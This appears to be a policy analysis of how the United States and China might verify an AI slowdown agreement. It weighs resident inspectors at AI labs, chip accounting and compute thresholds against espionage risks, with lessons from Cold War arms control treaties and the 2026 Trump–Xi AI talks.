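No international organization took part, which is normal for an agreement between two states. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In two-party agreements, 58 of 61 verification mechanisms relied on the parties' own inspectors. One treaty can contain several mechanisms, so these are not 61 independent examples, but the pattern is still clear.

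INF inspection, however, rested on a treaty that gave inspectors a right of entry, set inspection quotas and created a commission for disputes. The US Senate approved that treaty. A memorandum between ministries would bind a rival much less firmly.

Treaties between rivals have also protected monitoring from outside. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, ten clauses in the database forbid interference with national technical means and seven forbid concealment, and all 17 are in bilateral agreements. The United States and China could agree to similar clauses before either admits inspectors, for instance by promising not to put data centers underground or disguise their cooling equipment.

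Missiles were easier to monitor than AI is. A missile has to leave the factory on a large vehicle, while a trained model may never leave the data center. Finding one banned missile is also enough to prove a violation, but finding AI chips is not, because they can do permitted work too.

Even with missiles, watching known sites could miss work done elsewhere. The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The missile came from a different manufacturer, so a team at the Votkinsk gate might not have noticed it even if the inspections had continued.

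### Could inspectors verify a slowdown now?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the Cold War comparison fails. He said in September 2026 that China had already rejected slowing its most advanced AI work, and that nobody could check whether it kept such a promise. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, as the Associated Press reported.

The evidence on smuggling and hidden sites gives this view a good deal of support. Epoch AI's lowest estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. At 40 percent of their peak speed, that many chips could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than the estimate for training Grok 4. The chips are probably scattered over many small clusters, which would make such a large training run difficult, but American inspectors would not know where to look for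 them. China also makes AI chips that appear in no American sales record, and its government has power over the electricity companies, the police and anyone who might talk to an inspector. If the United States slowed its own companies and China cheated, the United States could lose its lead without getting restraint from China in return.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that the United States and China could verify a slowdown with existing methods by placing inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the laboratories and data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. AI companies already keep most of these records to track their compute and archive their research, so they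 would mainly need to let the inspectors read them. AI systems could search the records for anything suspicious.

This access would reveal far more than a chip count. Inspectors could check whether the jobs that use the most compute are research on better AI. They could check how long AI agents work without supervision, or whether a company is letting AI start training runs on its own. They could also see what skills a dataset is meant to teach, which would let two governments permit training for medical diagnosis and forbid training for AI research. A rule like that is almost impossible to check from electricity use or chip counts.

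The plan in AI Frontiers for finding hidden projects relies on there being few chip manufacturers. Inspectors would compare all the manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, and use satellite images and power data to look for any missing chips. The comparison would not show where those chips were, and chips smuggled years ago may have left no trail.

The proposal is much more convincing for declared laboratories than for undeclared sites. A company would find it hard to run a large forbidden project among hundreds of employees while foreign inspectors read their messages. But a government that wanted to cheat could move the project and a few dozen researchers somewhere else. Nobody has tried placing resident foreign inspectors at an AI company. If each country had five leading laboratories, with thirty resident inspectors at each, as at Votkinsk, each side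 would need 150 inspectors. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 for the whole world.

Sacks and AI Frontiers are therefore partly talking about different things. Resident inspectors could probably verify what the known laboratories do, which contradicts the claim that no commitment is verifiable. But the inspectors could not show that a country has no secret project, which is the assurance Sacks appears to want.

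### The price in secrets

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defense and strategy, points out.

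In a hypothetical year with 100 suspicious tremors, 10 of them secret tests, three random visits would have about a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have about a 53 percent chance. Even seven visits would leave plenty of room for cheating, and each would give foreign officers a chance to spy. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

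An article in War on the Rocks predicts the same trade-off with AI and says it could get worse over time. It builds on work by political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows whether a rival complies can also show where the rival is vulnerable. The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Missile silos are easy to see from space and have only one use, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets.

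An AI data center has features of both. It is large and needs a lot of power, like a missile base, but the same chips may serve customers, train a new model and analyze intelligence. Inspectors who ask how the chips are connected and how busy they are could also learn how fast the country can switch its compute to other uses and which sites do military work.

Less intrusive monitoring reduces this exposure but does not end it. Even reports that give only total chip use may reveal, over time, how often a laboratory runs large experiments. Outage records may show how reliable its equipment is. A rival can combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, and can keep the data until it has better AI to analyze them. Better analysis also helps to catch violations, so the two governments could not simply ban it.

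A War on the Rocks article recommends monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. On-site analysis and the other methods for checking workloads are meant to do this, but the article considers them unproven against a state.

AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are leaking anyway. AI researchers change jobs, publish their work and share discoveries on company messaging systems, and a foreign government can bribe insiders or break into networks. If China can already steal most of what it wants, admitting its inspectors would give away less than it seems. This is probably partly right, but a resident inspector with permission to read everything would get a complete and reliable picture, while a thief gets only some of the files and cannot be sure what is missing. AI Frontiers also suggests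 that, if inspection failed, either country could slow the other by sabotaging its training runs. An inspector's knowledge of the other side's systems would be very useful for such sabotage, and both governments would realize this before they let inspectors in.

The exchange could also be unequal. Most leading American models are closed, while Chinese companies publish the weights of many of theirs, so American inspectors in China might learn less new information than Chinese inspectors in the United States. They would still see training data and methods, which companies can keep secret even when they publish a model.

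Governments could make inspections less intrusive by asking for less. War on the Rocks analyzes an agreement meant to avoid surprise, under which each side would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no limit on how powerful the models could be. Inspectors would need chip inventories and records of large jobs, but could leave most of the companies' messages and research plans alone.

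### Where the positions part

The most important disagreement is probably over how small a violation can be and still matter. The table shows how many H100s a cheater would need to reach several limits in 90 days, with the chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed | Power without cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 32,500 | About 41 megawatts |
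| 10^25 FLOP | About 3,250 | About 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 325 | About 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 (half a server) | About 5 kilowatts |

A government would have a reasonable chance of finding a 41-megawatt site using satellites and power data. A site with 325 chips could be in any of many thousands of buildings, and half a server would fit in a cupboard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Two governments that cared only about runs above 10^26 FLOP could accept much weaker monitoring.

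Inspectors will also have to find smaller violations as training becomes more efficient. IFP thinks efficiency may improve at least tenfold a year, which would shrink the cluster they need to look for from about 32,500 chips to about 325 in two years. An agreement that inspectors can verify this year might need a much lower limit, and much closer monitoring, by the time both governments have ratified it.

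How quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on how much advantage a rival could gain in a few months. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days and inspectors discover it after 30, the other side has 60 days to protest, impose sanctions or restart its own work before the run ends. An annual visit might come nine months after the run had finished. Resident inspectors could report a violation at a declared laboratory within days, but detection at a hidden site would depend on intelligence and informants.

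As War on the Rocks explains, warning is worth having if a small lead tends to disappear. If a lead of a few months could become permanent dominance, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring, and the trailing country would have a strong reason to cheat. Nobody knows whether a small lead in AI would fade or become permanent, and the two sides of the American debate disagree about the size of the current lead. In September, Trump put it at a year or more, while IFP puts it at about eight months.

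It is also unclear how valuable the secrets are, though governments could partly answer this. American officials could ask how much of what a Chinese inspector would see at a particular laboratory has already reached China. If most of it has, the AI Frontiers argument would be the stronger one for that laboratory.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI but had announced no inspections. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They scheduled the next round for November 27, according to UDN. The Russian state agency Sputnik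 reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise appears in no written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper's account, mentions only a more general call by Xi to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because an inspector would have to know how a commander had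 reached a decision.

The incident channel depends on each side reporting its own accidents. China analyst Paul Triolo, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on which ones to pass on. If a company hid an accident from its own government, the other government wouldn't learn of it through the channel either.

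A second War on the Rocks (2026) article treats the September steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and reduce the risk of misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The INF Treaty, which provided for on-site inspections, came 24 years after the hotline, so such measures do not lead quickly to inspections, if they lead there at all. They are also easy to drop, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing the military information it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

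IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare for verification without committing to a slowdown. The two sides would discuss which monitoring technologies they might use and whether to rely on each other's auditors or on third parties. At home, the United States would test the technology, build a data center designed for verification, and improve its intelligence on foreign compute. These steps would be useful even if no agreement followed. The dialogue is in tension with IFP's call for tighter chip controls, which might extend the American lead to more than two years. IFP argues that a longer lead would give American companies time to be careful, but Beijing may see only the controls. In September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for both chip restrictions and cooperation with China, the Global Times described the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

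Engineers have begun some of the preparation. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot system on a rack of H200s. Amodo builds verification equipment and hopes to see more of it. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team that attacks its monitoring devices and publishes both the failures and the successes.

The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1988, when each measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. This Joint Verification Experiment let both see how the equipment worked before they relied on it. An American and a Chinese team could do something similar at one data center in each country, running harmless jobs on chips that hold no company's secrets. They would learn whether the methods work and how much else the measurements reveal, which War on the Rocks says nobody knows.

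China may want to see American inspectors at American companies first. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only once the United States had shown that its safety rules worked on its own companies. AI Frontiers also describes a scenario in which Washington inspects American companies first and then offers China a mutual audit. Starting with domestic inspections would give inspectors practice and require no foreign consent.

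### What a treaty body would add

An international organization's neutrality would matter most if the United States wanted other countries to join sanctions against China, because they might suspect a political motive behind an American report.

A treaty body also has an advantage in challenge inspections, which one state demands because it suspects another. In the database that Chennery and colleagues used, international inspectors are responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. An accused government can probably admit an international team with less embarrassment than its accuser's officers. International inspectors also tend to have access to wider areas, which would help in a search for hidden chips, while states' own inspectors look more closely at particular items. But states have been reluctant to demand challenge inspections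 even of a great power's friends, and at AI sites the suspect would be a great power itself.

Cost becomes a strong argument for an international body once more countries join. If ten governments each wanted to inspect the other nine, they would need 90 sets of visits. One organization could inspect all ten, share the results, and invest in equipment. Treaty organizations use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

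A treaty body would give countries without chips or large markets a voice. If the United States and China inspected only each other, they could keep the results to themselves, or each could overlook the other's violations in return for silence about its own. Brazil or Kenya could do little about it. As members of a treaty body, they might at least receive the inspection reports and vote on the budget.

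Existing designs offer rivals only limited help in inspecting each other without an international body. The 2025 draft treaty would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, and the two powers would also verify compliance for themselves. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Its designers concede that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty, that sensitive information could leak, and that the political will for it does not exist.

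*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would write standards, monitor companies and data centers, and share the benefits of AI. It would begin with joint model tests by national AI institutes and add inspections of data centers last. Countries that failed to meet its standards could lose access to advanced chips. Belfield would prefer to limit inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might only check random racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitors. The agency could reassure allies about one another. But Belfield expects it to leave out China, because of the general rivalry, Chinese anger about chip controls, and fear of espionage. It would then have no access to the sites that worry Washington most.

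The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to settle its model agreement for inspections. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would reach the same point in 2040. Governments might move faster after a serious accident, but companies can slow them down. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspectorate. An AI agency would also have to keep its rules up to date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change enough to require new procedures every 6 to 24 months, whereas the OPCW still works largely with procedures from 1997.

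The two studies of the arms control database reach different conclusions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral inspection will not be enough for a technology that so many countries use, and want a new organization modeled on the OPCW. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments inspecting laboratories bilaterally, and meanwhile lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate. Starting bilaterally looks more practical for the United States and China, because it needs the consent of two governments instead of dozens and could cover a few sites at first.

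Third-party auditors, which IFP suggests as a topic for the dialogue, could make the findings somewhat more neutral without a new organization. Each side might choose from a list of Swiss or Singaporean experts that the other had approved. The experts could make less military use of what they saw than a rival's officers could, but both governments would still have to trust them with company secrets. They would also depend on Washington and Beijing for their next visit, which could make it hard to report cheating by either one.
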